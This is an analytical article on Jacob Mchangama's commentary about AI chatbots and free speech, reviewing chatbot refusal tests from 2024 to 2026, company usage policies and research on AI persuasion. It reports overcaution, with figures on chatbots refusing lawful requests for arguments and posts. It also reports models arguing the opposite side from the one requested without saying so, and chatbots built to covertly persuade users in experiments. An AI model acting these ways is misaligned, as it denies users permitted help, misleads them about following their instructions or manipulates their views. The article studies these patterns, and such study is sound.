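# Jacob Mchangama's public commentary on AI and freedom of expression

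## Who Mchangama is and where he has spoken about AI

Jacob Mchangama is a Danish human rights lawyer. He founded and directs The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. From 2023 to 2025 he argued in op-eds, interviews and talks that limits on AI chatbots can also limit what people may read, ask and think about. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are a conversational form of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content at a user's request. Much of the public debate at the time focused instead on the fear that generative AI would spread hate speech and lies on a large scale.

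Mchangama came to AI from earlier debates about blasphemy, hate speech and social media. In 2026 he told Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that free speech in the Copenhagen of his youth was "like breathing the air". That changed with the Danish cartoon affair of the mid-2000s, when people responded to the drawings with killings and many Danes began to wonder whether free speech should include a right to offend. He also saw the left and right switch positions. The left was wary of free speech during the cartoon affair, but when a centre-right government wanted to restrict hate preachers, people on the left objected and people on the right who had been absolutists became willing to compromise. He concluded that it is hard to find a group that supports free speech consistently.

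In Denmark, Mchangama founded Justitia, which The Future of Free Speech describes as a think tank promoting the rule of law and fundamental rights. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, described The Future of Free Speech as a collaboration between Justitia and Vanderbilt University, where the project began work in April 2023. Mchangama is a research professor at Vanderbilt and a senior fellow at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. FIRE's *Jacob Mchangama* page lists his best-known book, *Free Speech: A History From Socrates to Social Media* (2022). He and the First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff published a second book in 2026.

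Mchangama is an advocate and runs an advocacy organisation. This matters when weighing his evidence, because the chatbot tests his AI commentary relies on most come from his own think tank.

Mchangama usually writes about AI with Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a senior research fellow at the think tank. They wrote its first report on chatbot policies in February 2024 and several op-eds later. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) quotes Calvet-Bademunt, without Mchangama, on how heavy restriction narrows the range of perspectives available to chatbot users.

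### The free speech recession and elite panic

Mchangama reuses two ideas from his earlier work when he writes about AI. One is the "free speech recession", his name for a worldwide decline in respect for free expression, which he thinks has become acute in the digital age. He includes open democracies in this decline as well as China, Russia and Iran. In the interview with York, he said that democracies increasingly treat free speech as a Trojan horse for their enemies, and so think mainly of the danger of speech when they draft laws on disinformation, hate speech and extremism.

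Mchangama attributes much of this to "elite panic". In UnHerd's *Beware the WEF’s new misinformation panic* (2024), he wrote that this panic recurs when a new medium widens access to public debate and the people who used to control that access fear what an uneducated public will do with it. He counted three waves in the digital age. The first followed the belief that Russian disinformation had helped decide the 2016 US election, and the second came with Covid-19. The third was the fear of AI-made falsehoods, which the World Economic Forum had just ranked among the gravest threats facing humanity.

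As evidence that measures against misinformation do harm, Mchangama cited 91 laws against false or misleading information passed around the world between 2016 and 2022, whose results included arrests of journalists. The count supports the claim that governments legislated a great deal, but it doesn't show whether they acted out of panic or in response to a real problem. Mchangama conceded in the same op-ed that online lies can cause real harm. "Elite panic" is a theory about why people are afraid, and whether their fear is justified requires separate evidence for each new technology.

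He had been more tentative three months earlier. The Future of Free Speech's *Symposium on AI, Free Speech, and Human Rights* (2023), the think tank's summary of a conference it held with Vanderbilt in Nashville, records his welcome speech. He compared AI to the printing press and recalled that people had also feared the telegraph, the radio and the internet. But he allowed that AI might be different, because a scribe had to write by hand, a printer had to set the type, and social media still depends on what its users post, while generative AI can produce a persuasive argument from a few words of instruction. This is a considerable concession, since the comparison with earlier technologies is what makes the panic over AI look foolish.

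Mchangama's preferred remedy, counter-speech, also predates his interest in chatbots. It means answering hateful or false speech instead of suppressing it. At the time of the symposium, his team was working with Vanderbilt's data scientists on an AI tool for counter-speech, with a name inspired by the abolitionist Frederick Douglass. He told WKRN, a Nashville television station, that users would enter their background and core beliefs and choose a voice, such as a comedian's, and the tool would help them push back against racism. His first public AI project thus treated the technology as an aid to speakers, though he acknowledged in the same interview that it could also generate harmful speech and disinformation.

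### What the law asks of states and of companies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government, but not private companies, from abridging freedom of speech. A law passed by Congress forbidding chatbots to discuss abortion would face a constitutional challenge, but a user would have no First Amendment claim against OpenAI if the company decided that ChatGPT should refuse the topic.

An AI company may have First Amendment rights of its own. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, told the Nashville symposium that the amendment protects AI-generated content. He said AI providers have a right to generate information and users have a right to receive it and pass it on, though providers could still be liable for content outside that protection, such as libel. First Amendment Watch's 2024 interview, *Vanderbilt’s Jacob Mchangama on the First Amendment Implications of Generative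 AI*, noted in its introduction that the courts' approach remained unclear. Officials may also pressure a company informally to change what its product will produce, a grey area between law and company choice that lawyers call jawboning.

International free-speech standards work differently. Their main text is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. A state may restrict that freedom only if it passes three tests:

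- **Legality.** The restriction must rest on a law clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim.** It must serve a purpose that the treaty recognises, such as protecting other people's rights, national security or public health.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** It must be needed for that purpose and go no further than the purpose requires.

*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) concludes that AI companies' usage policies, the published rules on what users may do with an AI system, do not meet the legality requirement. Under this requirement, people must be able to tell in advance what a restriction covers. For example, a government ban on "harmful" chatbot output would fail if it left "harmful" undefined.

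The treaty binds states, however, so a company that falls short of its standard has not broken it. Some companies have accepted the standard voluntarily. Alexandria Walden, who led Google's policy work on human rights, told the same symposium that Google had committed to respect the treaty. The criticism by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama has a clear basis when it is directed at a company that has made such a commitment. Against other companies it is a moral argument, and they can reply that choosing what their products will say is also an exercise of free expression.

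Index on Censorship opened its article with a Polish minister's remark that freedom of speech belongs to humans and not to artificial intelligence. Mchangama's argument is compatible with that view. In FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, he argued that people keep their right to receive speech when a machine generates it. Joan Barata, a fellow at the think tank, had offered a legal basis for this in Nashville, saying that Article 19 covers information however it comes into being and so most likely covers the output of an algorithm. Barata also called the question unexplored territory.

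### The AI commentary from 2023 to 2025

AI takes up a modest share of Mchangama's writing. The Future of Free Speech's *Jacob Mchangama* page lists 44 op-eds, from the UnHerd piece of January 2024 to a December 2025 piece on jawboning in the magazine Persuasion. Judging by their titles and openings, eight are about AI. The rest cover subjects such as Quran burnings, hate-speech laws, TikTok and Donald Trump. The FIRE op-ed, which the page doesn't list, is a ninth about AI.

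Some of the dates are firm. UnHerd and TIME date their own pieces, TIME on its *Jacob Mchangama* page, and Vanderbilt University's *Protecting Free Speech in the AI Era* (2024) dates a Washington symposium to 24 June. Others are approximate. The FIRE op-ed is undated but cites a poll from May 2025. The Future of Free Speech shows only the order of the late 2025 op-eds relative to press releases dated 17 October and 16 December. The Persuasion piece was out by 23 December, when RealClearBooks' *Chatbots Deserve Free Speech Rights, Too* (2025) linked to it. A video for the website Big Think was out by 18 November, when a blog reposted it as The Well's *Do LLMs follow the First Amendment?* (2025). The only podcast with an exact date is *AI Chatbots and the Future of Free Expression* (DiResta, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), an episode of Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*.

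| Date | Outlet or event | With | Subject | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 Oct 2023 | Nashville symposium | Gave the welcome, moderated a panel | AI, free speech and human rights | The Future of Free Speech |
| Oct 2023 | WKRN, TV interview | Alone | AI and hate speech | WKRN |
| 15 Jan 2024 | UnHerd, op-ed | Alone | Fear of AI disinformation | UnHerd |
| 26 Feb 2024 | TIME, op-ed | Jules White | Chatbot guardrails | TIME |
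| 2024, after the TIME piece | First Amendment Watch, interview | Alone | Generative AI and the First Amendment | First Amendment Watch |
| Apr 2024 | The Conversation, op-ed | Calvet-Bademunt | Chatbot refusals | Place in list, The Future of Free Speech |
| 24 June 2024 | Washington symposium | Gave opening remarks, sat on a panel | AI and the First Amendment | Vanderbilt University |
| 27 Sept 2024 | MSNBC, op-ed | Not stated | California's law on AI disinformation | FIRE |
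| 2024, probably | Information Labs, podcast | Guest | Chatbot refusals | Place in list, The Future of Free Speech |
| May 2025 or later | FIRE, op-ed | Alone | Public support for limits on AI content | FIRE |
| Late 2025 | MSNBC, op-ed | Calvet-Bademunt | Trump's campaign against "woke AI" | The Future of Free Speech |
| By 18 Nov 2025 | Big Think, video | Alone | Chatbot tests, open-source AI | The Well |
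| Late 2025 | Tech Policy Press, op-ed | Calvet-Bademunt | A Dutch warning about chatbots | The Future of Free Speech |
| Late 2025 | Lawfare, op-ed | Calvet-Bademunt | China's AI governance | The Future of Free Speech |
| 16 Dec 2025 | Lawfare, podcast | Jacob Shapiro | How AI models handle contested speech | DiResta and colleagues |
| By 23 Dec 2025 | Persuasion, op-ed | Alone | Official pressure on AI companies | RealClearBooks |

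The TIME essay often circulates under Mchangama's name alone, but The Future of Free Speech credits it to both Mchangama and Jules White, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt. FIRE's list also omits White from the essay's credit, so the California op-ed could have a co-author the list doesn't name.

Talks with "AI" or "digital" in their billing vary in how much they concern chatbots. The Washington symposium, which the think tank held with the Center for Democracy and Technology, was entirely about AI. Mchangama gave opening remarks and sat on the panel about how companies balance free speech and safety, according to the programme in The Future of Free Speech's *Artificial Intelligence & The First Amendment*. An earlier symposium on "AI & Digital Regulation" covered the AI Act as one of several European Union laws, alongside those on online platforms and data protection. At the State of the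 Net conference in 2025 he spoke about governments, large technology companies and content moderation, and The Future of Free Speech does not mention AI in its description of the talk. The think tank's roundtable at Örebro University in Sweden on 1 December 2025 was entirely about generative AI, but it was a discussion among experts, and its announcement does not indicate what Mchangama himself said there.

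### The podcasts

There is no sign that Mchangama discussed chatbots on his podcast, *Clear and Present Danger: A History of Free Speech*. The show began in October 2017 and covered history from the trial of Socrates towards the present. The episode list on its website, Free Speech History, ends with an episode on free speech and racial justice dated 21 August 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

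The confusion probably comes from a change of name. The feed is now called *This Week in Free Speech*, and in *This Week In Free Speech with Jacob Mchangama*, Mchangama promises a weekly conversation about current developments. The episodes are still the old ones, although their audio files have time stamps from March 2023, when a programme about chatbots would have made sense. One podcast directory lists 47 episodes, the newest from August 2020, and none is about generative AI.

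Mchangama's known podcast appearances on AI were on other people's programmes, Information Labs and *Scaling Laws*. The Future of Free Speech lists roughly eighty podcasts, videos and talks, but only four have AI in the title. Several other AI conversations on the think tank's site feature his colleague Ashkhen Kazaryan, a First Amendment lawyer, so they aren't evidence of his views.

The published record of the two podcasts is limited. Information Labs describes its episode in one sentence, giving the topic as the high rate of chatbot refusals and the possible conflict with free speech. Lawfare's longer description mentions a tension between free expression and concerns about manipulation, but Mchangama shared that episode with Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton political scientist, and the description does not attribute any point to either man. The Big Think video is better evidence of Mchangama's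 views because it has a transcript. His signed op-eds are better still, although the arguments in those he co-wrote belong equally to his co-author.

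## Chatbot refusals and access to information

Most of the restrictions Mchangama criticises are lawful, and he accepts that companies may set their own rules, but he argues that free expression can still suffer. People increasingly turn to chatbots for information, and a few companies decide what those chatbots will produce. These companies' rules are vaguer and broader than international free-speech standards would allow for a government. When a chatbot refuses a lawful request, the user loses access to information or ideas, often without learning why.

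On this view, a person can lose something without being silenced. *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), a philosopher's essay on the Blog of the APA, examines this possibility through two imaginary governments that ban the sale of certain chatbots. Mchangama needs a stronger claim because no government has acted in his cases.

It is hard to tell how far chatbots have become a main source of information, because user counts don't measure how much of what people know comes from them. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cited a survey in which 45% of Americans were using generative AI by September 2023, and about a third of those users, or roughly 15% of the population, did so to learn about topics that interested them. They also put ChatGPT at 100 million weekly users that November. By August 2025 it was approaching 700 million, according to a news report cited by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and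 Anzabi (2025).

### Lenny Bruce and the word processor

Mchangama and Jules White built their February 2024 essay in TIME around Lenny Bruce, an American comedian of the 1950s and 60s who was convicted of obscenity for his profane routines and posthumously pardoned in 2003. Replies from ChatGPT and Gemini praised Bruce as groundbreaking, but both chatbots refused when Mchangama and White asked for specific examples of how he had pushed the boundaries of free speech. ChatGPT's reply ruled out slurs, blasphemy, sexual language and profanity, while Gemini's warned that Bruce's words could harm some audiences without careful framing.

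When Mchangama and White wrote that AI should augment human reasoning, not replace it, they had in mind guardrails like these, which in their view give users a conclusion but withhold the evidence needed to test it. A reader who learns that Bruce was groundbreaking but can't see any of his jokes has to take that judgment on trust. The example illustrates the argument well, but it covers only one comedian and two chatbots, and the essay doesn't report whether a reworded request would have worked.

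Mchangama and White conceded that much of what chatbots refuse to provide is available through a search engine or on YouTube. They responded that Microsoft and Google were adding generative AI to search, word processing and email, and they imagined a future word processor that stops its user from criticising or even analysing a topic that an AI has classed as harmful. They acknowledged that, at the time, people could still write and send whatever they liked in Word and Gmail.

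Mchangama repeated the warning in late 2025, in Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here’s why that matters*. Neither the essay nor the video gives a case of a word processor blocking its user, so that part of his warning is still a prediction. The worry about search is more immediate. If an AI-written summary replaces a list of links, search becomes less useful as the fallback that makes a chatbot's refusal tolerable.

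### The companies' rules

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama based their claim about vague rules on the terms of service and usage policies of AI21 Labs, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection. They collected the documents on 8 January 2024 and compared them with criteria that UN free-speech experts had proposed for internet companies. To meet these criteria, a rule on misinformation had to define the term and state the harm it was meant to prevent. A rule on hate speech had to specify whom it protected, why the company restricted the speech, what kind of speech it covered and which users, such as journalists, were exempt.

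All six companies failed on every point. Google banned content that "promotes or encourages hatred" without further detail. Inflection banned content that might spread misinformation but didn't define the term. Cohere's definition covered harmful false claims about government policies or public figures, but Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama feared that such a rule could be used to enforce an official version of events.

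They also argued that chatbots should have looser hate-speech rules than social media. The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN guide to identifying incitement to hatred, lists the reach of the speech as one of six factors to consider. A chatbot's answer normally goes only to the person who asked for it, while a social media post also reaches people who didn't. Yet the chatbot companies' hate-speech rules were broader than those of the social media platforms the think tank had studied earlier.

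The policies are public, so anyone can check the finding that they are vague. It is less certain whether the UN criteria suit chatbots, because conversations with a chatbot are private and go back and forth, as Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 chapter. They reviewed eight companies, using documents from May and June 2025, and found only modest improvement. They gave four companies credit for defining disinformation, but admitted to marking leniently. No company explained the harm behind every part of its disinformation rule. xAI, which makes Grok, had no rule on hate speech or disinformation.

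### The January 2024 test

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama tested the chatbots by submitting 28 prompts to each of them once, on 8 and 10 January 2024. Ten prompts asked for the arguments behind a view that some people hold. The other 18 asked for a Facebook post defending a position, usually with a matching prompt for the opposite side. The topics included abortion, transgender athletes, colonialism, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. They called this material "soft" hate speech, meaning speech that may hurt members of a community but isn't intended to harm them and doesn't amount to incitement. They excluded Cohere's chatbot because its answers were unreliable, leaving 140 answers from five chatbots.

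The scoring was generous, since an answer passed if it contained the requested content, however many warnings came with it. When asked why some people oppose transgender athletes in women's tournaments, Inflection's chatbot Pi wrote 55 words on their reasons and 92 on why they were wrong, and the answer passed.

The chatbots refused 58 of the 140 prompts, or 41%. AI21's chatbot refused 7%, ChatGPT 29%, Gemini and Pi 54% each, and Claude 64%. In an article for The Conversation, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt rounded the overall figure to 40% and pointed out refusals that favoured one side. All five chatbots refused to write a post against transgender women's participation in women's tournaments, but four wrote one in favour. The results on banning abortion followed the same pattern. In a 2023 Gallup poll cited in the report, 69% of Americans thought transgender athletes should play only on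 teams matching their birth gender, so the chatbots refused to argue for a majority view. Claude refused all 18 requests for Facebook posts, so its refusals did not favour one side.

The test is weaker evidence about access to information. Of the 58 refusals, 55 were for Facebook posts. The chatbots answered 47 of the 50 requests for arguments, and Gemini accounted for all three failures. A user who wanted to know why people oppose abortion could nearly always find out, but often couldn't get help writing a post that gave those reasons. Losing that help hinders someone who wants to speak, but it doesn't deny them the information.

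Asking chatbots for Facebook posts also complicates the comparison with social media, because such posts are written for an audience. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama replied that controls belong at the point of publication, where Facebook has its own rules, and that most of the posts they requested could have complied with those rules. They also acknowledged that a company might want to make divisive posts slightly harder to produce.

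Gizmodo provided better evidence that chatbots withheld information. In March 2024, it put 20 sensitive questions to five chatbots. Gemini declined ten, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI declined the same three, and Grok declined none, although it equivocated on most. One of the questions was how to extract the drug DMT, so not every refusal involved political debate.

### The 268 prompts and the 2025 results

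In the Big Think video and his FIRE op-ed, Mchangama has since given the number of prompts in the 2024 test as 268, but the published report documents only 140 scored answers, or 168 with Cohere's chatbot included. Running the same 28 prompts on more chatbots wouldn't produce 268, which isn't a multiple of 28. He may have been counting prompts from a later round, but neither source explains the figure or breaks it down by model.

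According to the op-ed, chatbots refused more than 40% of prompts in 2024 and about 25% when the team repeated the test in 2025. In the video, Mchangama welcomed the drop but named DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as an exception, especially on topics sensitive in China.

The chapter published in October 2025 is a firmer basis for comparison. Between 26 August and 10 September, the team submitted 64 prompts, 24 asking for arguments and 40 for Facebook posts, once to each of eight models. The team counted answers that contradicted the request as refusals, but not answers that complied and added counterarguments. The models refused 85 of the 512 prompts, about 17%.

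| Developer and 2025 model | Refused in Jan 2024 | Refused in 2025 | Arguments refused, 2025 | Facebook posts refused, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not tested | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not tested | 5% | 0% | 7% |
| Mistral AI, Mistral Medium 3.1 | Not tested | 5% | 0% | 7% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 9% | 0% | 15% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 29% | 20% | 0% | 32% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Not tested | 20% | 21% | 20% |
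| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 27% | 0% | 42% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-A22B | Not tested | 47% | 25% | 60% |

Refusals fell at all three companies tested in both years, most of all at Google. The balance between arguments and posts hardly changed, so it can't explain the drop. But the team added prompts and switched from free web chatbots to programming interfaces, which give software direct access to a model. A manual check of 12 prompts per model found no significant difference between the interfaces and the chatbots, so real improvement is the most likely explanation, though its exact size is uncertain.

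The six American and French models refused no requests for arguments. The two Chinese models refused some, on subjects such as Taiwan, the Uyghurs and the Tiananmen massacre. In this test, the original complaint no longer applied to the leading Western models when they were asked for information about controversial opinions.

The results also weaken the link between vague rules and refusals, because refusals fell sharply while the rules stayed vague. Mistral's model answered 95% of prompts, although the company did poorly on policies. Results from 2024 had hinted at this, when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only one of the 28 prompts as a breach of its policies, yet ChatGPT refused eight. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues make a narrower argument for clear rules, which still holds despite the good results. They argue that without such rules, a company can reverse its progress and nobody outside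 will know why.

The chapter also ranks the companies' overall "free-speech culture", and Grok came first with 65% of the points. The prompt test accounted for only 16 of the 66 available points. The other 50 covered matters such as policies, transparency and support for different languages, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot refuses fewer prompts.

### Answers that change sides

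A chatbot can also accept a request and then argue the opposite. In the companion chapter *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) argued that small, hand-picked sets of prompts, including the one in the think tank's own 2024 test, can't show how often models restrict speech across a wide range of issues. They randomly selected 50 headlines from a collection drawn from 30 news outlets in June 2025 and used AI models to turn them into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models to answer each question yes and no, and to write a social media post for each side.

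They found no outright refusals. When asked for a post arguing "no", however, GPT-4o and DeepSeek each argued "yes" 22% of the time, Grok 6% and Gemini 3%. Direct answers to the questions nearly always took the requested side, so the problem again occurred mostly when the chatbots wrote for an audience.

Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to judge which side each text took, and it agreed with human coders 89% of the time, so some of the smaller differences could be errors. Some requests were also odd, such as one for a post arguing that event organisers needn't always put safety first, and a model's failure to write that post does little to suppress debate. Still, an answer that switches sides can be worse for a user than a refusal, because the user isn't told that the model has ignored the instruction.

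### Political criticism in 2026

In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions at Meta's platforms, ran the largest of these tests, on ten models from six companies, and found a different pattern. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers leaders and institutions in ten places. Five, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five, including the United States, Britain and Japan, have no such laws or barely enforce them. The Board repeated every prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and one of the ten models was Meta's, though the Board states that Meta had no role in the research.

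Two of the seven prompts asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem criticising the target. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the freer places and 34% about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III on all five attempts, but refused on all five for Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where such flyers are legal.

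Refusal rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers and poems, while GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter for both groups of countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the freer places and 59% for the restrictive ones, a wider gap than that of either DeepSeek model. This undercuts Mchangama's treatment of Chinese models as the exception, at least when the subject is foreign rulers. Taiwan is a free society but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, which suggests that something other than local law also affects the results.

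The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause. Training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions could all produce the same pattern, and a model's explanation of its own refusal isn't reliable evidence. The Board tested the underlying models instead of consumer apps, with the cloud providers' additional filters switched off. Other companies build products on these models, so a restriction in a model can carry over into all of those products. The Board didn't test them, but it identified a plausible way for restrictions to spread as Mchangama fears in the TIME essay.

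Counting refusals also misses differences in the answers chatbots give. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in Nature in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy.

### What the tests leave out

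None of these studies followed people after a refusal, so they don't show whether refusals change what people believe. A user might reword the request, try a search engine, give up or become more curious about the forbidden view. Caroline De Cock, head of research at Information Labs, argued in Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* that refusals restrict thought itself, because talking to a chatbot is like writing in a private notebook. Speaking to Big Think, Mchangama suggested something similar.

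The rates also do not show how often ordinary users are refused, since the researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble. The think tank ran its tests in English, tried each prompt once and asked no follow-up questions. Meta reported, in figures cited in the 2025 chapter, that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier version.

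### Company speech, switching and open models

The companies' claim to free speech of their own has some support. Quartz, which also carried the Gizmodo test, observed that a chatbot's answers look much more like the company speaking for itself than search results do. Developers sued by families who blame chatbots for harm to teenagers have made a related argument in court. They say that restricting what the chatbots produce would be unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. FIRE filed a brief in one of these cases arguing that the First Amendment protects AI output. If it does, a company also has a good claim to protection when it decides to leave something out.

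Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt acknowledge that companies have this freedom, but argue that market power gives the largest ones an outsized effect on access to information, so they should voluntarily adopt a culture of free speech. They suggest that chatbots add context or opposing facts, or let users adjust the settings, instead of refusing. Their argument works as an appeal to companies, but it wouldn't justify forcing them to produce speech they object to.

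The appeal still depends on users having few alternatives. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama had no reliable market-share data in 2024, so they inferred concentration from the startups' dependence on computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also describes major AI products as consolidated in the hands of a few companies. But a small number of companies doesn't guarantee uniform answers. By late 2025, a user whom Claude refused could probably get the post from Grok, Llama or Mistral. In their Conversation article, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama warned that refusals might drive users to chatbots that specialise in hateful content, which assumes that alternatives exist.

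Switching works less well when an employer chooses the software, or when the user doesn't notice that an answer argues the opposite side from the one requested. Mchangama's main structural remedy is open-source AI, which he recommended to Big Think. He argued that if anyone can modify a model, no single company becomes a choke point. He didn't propose banning proprietary models. The 2024 report also noted the concern that open models have fewer safeguards and can help people with bad intentions.

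Three of the eight models tested in 2025 were open-weight, meaning that outsiders can download and alter the model's internal parameters, usually with some limits on use. One of them, Alibaba's, refused more than any other model in the test, while the closed Grok 4 refused nothing. An open model may therefore be heavily restricted when it is released. Its advantage is that outsiders can try to remove the restrictions, though this takes skill and computing power that most people lack. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama chose free web chatbots for their first test because they assumed that ordinary people would use those. Open models help such users only if another company or a volunteer turns one into a product they can easily use.

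## Which harms justify limits on AI output

In his 2024 interview with First Amendment Watch, Mchangama said that chatbot guardrails should focus on narrow categories of real and serious harm, such as biological weapons. He contrasted these with "very subjective categories like hate speech and misinformation", for which he doubted that anyone could write a meaningful guardrail. He expected that any company that tried would remove too much.

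He gave no other example in the interview, but the same reasoning covers child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Both have identifiable victims, and a company can usually recognise such material without judging anyone's opinions.

Mchangama distinguishes harms that justify limits partly by how serious they are and partly by how easily people can define them, and the two don't always go together. A false election date is misinformation, but anyone can check it, and it could keep people from voting. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a student or from someone planning an attack, so even a guardrail against weapons is hard to define precisely. Mchangama's objection is stronger against rules on disputed opinions than against rules on specific, checkable falsehoods.

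Mchangama's view of which harms justify limits is only a recommendation to companies, which he said have the right to adopt whatever guardrails they want. He said a First Amendment problem would arise if the government ordered them to filter out criticism of itself or other information it disliked. But he thought filtering by a few dominant companies might be the larger problem.

### Private conversations

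Mchangama's argument for giving chatbots looser rules than social media has three premises, the last of which he implied without stating:

1. What a chatbot writes goes only to the person who asked for it.
2. Offensive or discriminatory text becomes public only if that person posts it somewhere.
3. Speech that reaches the public can do more harm than speech that stays private.

The argument works well for insults and incitement, which need an audience to do harm, but not for weapon-making instructions, which are dangerous as soon as one person has them. Mchangama can therefore support a guardrail against such instructions without contradicting himself.

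Chatbots also now reach people who never chose to consult one. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns in the 2026 American midterms experimented with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

Mchangama said he had no great answer about where to draw the line on defamation by AI or who should be liable for it. A Georgia radio host had sued OpenAI for libel after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about him. Mchangama thought it might matter whether a reasonable reader would see that the claim was false, and whether the chatbot made the same mistake consistently. If ChatGPT called him a mass murderer only when he looked himself up, that might not be much of a problem, but it would be worse if everyone who searched for his name got the same answer.

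In that last case each conversation is private, but together they could damage his reputation as badly as a newspaper article. The same applies to a hateful or misleading answer that a chatbot gives to a million people separately. Mchangama's uncertainty about libel therefore exposes a weakness in his argument from privacy, in which he considers one conversation at a time.

### The word processor

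Mchangama also compares a chatbot with the software on his laptop. Word and an email program let people write and spread false information and hate speech much faster than they otherwise could. Yet people don't generally expect Microsoft to block false sentences, and he thought most would be "creeped out" if Word or Outlook tried. Generative AI is also a general-purpose tool that can help produce brilliant work or crude and misleading work. If it is like a word processor in the ways that matter, the person using it should be responsible for what it produces.

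He also repeated the warning from the TIME essay that guardrails could spread from chatbots to everyday software. He noted that Google already uses AI to keep spam out of Gmail, so it could presumably filter out messages about elections or minorities.

The comparison with Word is weakest when a chatbot is used to compose text and persuade people. Someone writing in Word has to think of the sentences, while a chatbot supplies the facts, the argument and the wording. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a false story about a local candidate, in fifty versions for fifty groups of voters. Mchangama can reasonably hold him responsible because he chose to lie, but the chatbot made the fifty stories much easier to produce than Word would have.

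The comparison is harder to apply to a woman who asks a chatbot whether a new tax is a good idea and changes her mind because of several false claims in its answer. She didn't write the claims or ask for anything false. Holding the user responsible would mean blaming the person who was misled.

Mchangama replies that people should be sceptical. He told First Amendment Watch that users shouldn't treat AI systems as "oracles and truth machines", and should ask follow-up questions and consult other sources. He also asked how different generative AI really is from Word and Gmail, but left the question open. Research on persuasion has since provided part of an answer.

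### Evidence on AI persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked online participants to rate a position on British policy, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rate it again. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, participants could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

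The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

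Participants' sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. This is a problem for Mchangama's reliance on scepticism, because users who can't recognise a doubtful claim have to check everything or trust everything. It also weakens the comparison with Word, which supplies no claims.

Other evidence supports his view that people exaggerate the danger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. They concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots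 can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

The field experiment covered only one policy, and its chatbot waited for users to raise the subject. A chatbot that introduced politics itself might have more effect, or might annoy people into leaving. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again, typically ten months later. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies. Covert persuasion is hard to detect, so it may still happen, but the lack of evidence is a good reason not to base broad restrictions on laboratory results alone.

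A rule against persuasion would also stop chatbots from weakening belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without being instructed to persuade, reduced such belief by about 12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that AI companies could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Mchangama has a similar fear, and a vague rule against misinformation would give companies more room to do this.

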